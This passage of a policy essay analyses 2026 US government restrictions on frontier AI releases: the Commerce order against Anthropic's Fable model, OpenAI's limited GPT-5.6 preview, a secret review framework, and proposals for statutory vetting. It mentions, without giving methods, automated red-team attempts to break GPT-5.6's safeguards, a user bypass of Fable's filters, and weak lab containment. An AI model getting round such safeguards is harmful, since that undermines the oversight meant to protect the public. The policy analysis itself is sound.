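OpenAI's record is even less clear. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one standard AI chip for automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. About 2,100 such chips could do that in two weeks, so all of this work could have come after the order against Anthropic. But OpenAI described several weeks of testing before the preview, and some of it probably began before the order. Altman's "many changes" might have been important new protections or just changes to the launch plan.

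OpenAI might have limited the launch even without Anthropic's example. The June executive order had already described early access for trusted partners, and Anthropic had restricted an earlier Mythos model in April. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to its rival. It very likely did, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much that mattered. According to The Information, Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible, which suggests he expected refusing to delay the release more than complying would.

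The episode is much stronger evidence that a government will act. An administration committed to American dominance in AI withdrew Anthropic's newest model three days after launch, although the company was worth almost $1 trillion and officials who feared losing a race with China might have been expected to protect it. The government could do this partly because the sanction was limited. Customers still had Anthropic's older models, and the government could reverse its decision with a letter. This fits the argument that regulators use moderate sanctions more readily than revocation.

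The delays also affected both leading rivals, Anthropic for 18 days and OpenAI for 13, so neither could gain much ground while the other waited. Restricting only one lab would have given its competitor a reason to speed up.

The government did not accuse either lab of skipping a test or breaking a safety rule, so the episode does not show whether the threat of losing a launch would stop a lab from cutting a four-week test to two weeks.

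### Models that stay inside the company

Export controls apply when a company shares a technology with a foreigner, and the August framework applies when it plans a release. Neither depends on how dangerous the model is to run inside the lab. A company's American employees could have used a new model to write software and conduct AI research for six months without triggering the June order or the framework's review period.

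The June letter applied inside Anthropic, since it covered foreign employees. But its restrictions depended on nationality, so an American employee could have kept using Mythos for the company's riskiest experiments.

The framework may also restrict some internal use. Axios reports that during the 30-day review "employees" would have limited access to the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. It is unclear whether this means the company's employees, the government's or both. Even if it covers both, the restriction would last a month and start after a lab has trained the model and run most of its tests, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release.

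The July attack on Hugging Face shows a limit of such a review, because officials examining finished products would probably not have seen OpenAI's weak containment. The framework they completed soon afterwards had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release.

Controlling only releases also leaves much of the pressure to race in place. A lab that has to delay a launch loses sales, but it can still use the model to help build the next one. If reviews became slow or unpredictable, a lab might keep its best model internal for longer. That would make the public safer from misuse by customers, but the risk of accidents inside the lab would stay the same or grow.

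### Why arbitrary enforcement deters badly

Lutnick's final letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane points out. Other agencies had not reviewed the first order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

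The legal basis was also questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national. Sharing source code with a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but a Fable user reads the model's answers without seeing its code or weights. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such use as releasing the technology.

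One company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June, but Anthropic complied and negotiated. A lawsuit might have taken months, and Anthropic was losing customers each day offline. An order can therefore work as a threat even if a court might overturn it.

Stigler's point about punishing the innocent applies to unclear rules, because careful firms can be punished under them too. Suppose a restriction would cost a lab $2 billion, and officials would impose it on 30% of labs that cut corners and 20% of careful ones. Cutting a corner would then add only $200 million to a lab's expected losses, too little to deter it from taking the $500 million shortcut.

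If a careful lab could lower its risk from 20% to 5% by improving its relations with the White House, it would save $300 million on average. Following the safety standard saves it $200 million, so its managers would have a stronger financial reason to hire lobbyists than testers.

Anthropic had particular reason to worry about its relations with officials. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Amodei had also resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. The company was preparing to go public, which would be difficult if investors thought the government might shut off its products at any time. Lutnick addressed the letter ending the controls to Tom Brown, another Anthropic executive, rather than Amodei.

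In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) asks whether officials would have issued the same order after a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Fable. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives hypothetical examples of worse abuses. A president could give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back a model to help a rival company in which his family had invested. Secret rules would make such favouritism hard to detect.

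The evidence that the June order was retaliation is mixed. The administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, and it let Anthropic resume sales within three weeks. If the Politico report is right, officials also made a request before they issued an order, as a patient regulator would. But OpenAI received its request before launch and had time to plan, while Anthropic had to pull a product already on sale. The letters do not show whether officials were punishing a critic or reacting to a bypass that had surprised them.

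Secrecy also favours large firms over small ones. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, observes that a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model falls under a classified threshold. The selection of trusted partners gives companies another reason to take part, because early access is valuable. Companies that were not invited to the August meeting did not know the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, regards this as a benefit to the established labs. Published licensing conditions would still favour firms that can afford lawyers, but newcomers would be able to read the conditions.

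### Who should be able to stop a release

The administration's security case deserves to be taken seriously. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to Lutnick, officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could get hold of Anthropic's models. If somebody had found a way around all of Fable's filters, hostile governments could have used Mythos's hacking abilities within hours, so waiting for a full investigation might have taken too long.

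The Center for American Progress accepts part of this argument, allowing that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that a president took control of releases without Congress's permission and under rules nobody else could read. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the president.

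Opponents of vetting see the delay itself as harmful. In the executive order, Trump promised not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the retreat from compulsory testing in May shows that this view influenced the White House. Delay can also be a safety risk, because a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems before criminals attack them. This argument is strongest when other models can already do the same harm, as Anthropic said was true of the Amazon bypass, and weaker when a model would give attackers a new ability.

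Sexton wants compulsory checks before every frontier release, with decisions that expire and that the government can reverse. ARI adds that penalties for breaking the rules should not depend on "political whims". Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases. It said so on the night it lost Fable, and asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A lab that wanted only to escape control could easily have attacked the whole idea that evening.

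A statute could let the government act quickly. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, for example, would take effect before any hearing. Under the Act, Anthropic might still have lost Fable for some days in June, but the Commerce Secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A bypass that produced nothing beyond the abilities of eight other models would have been weak evidence of such a risk.
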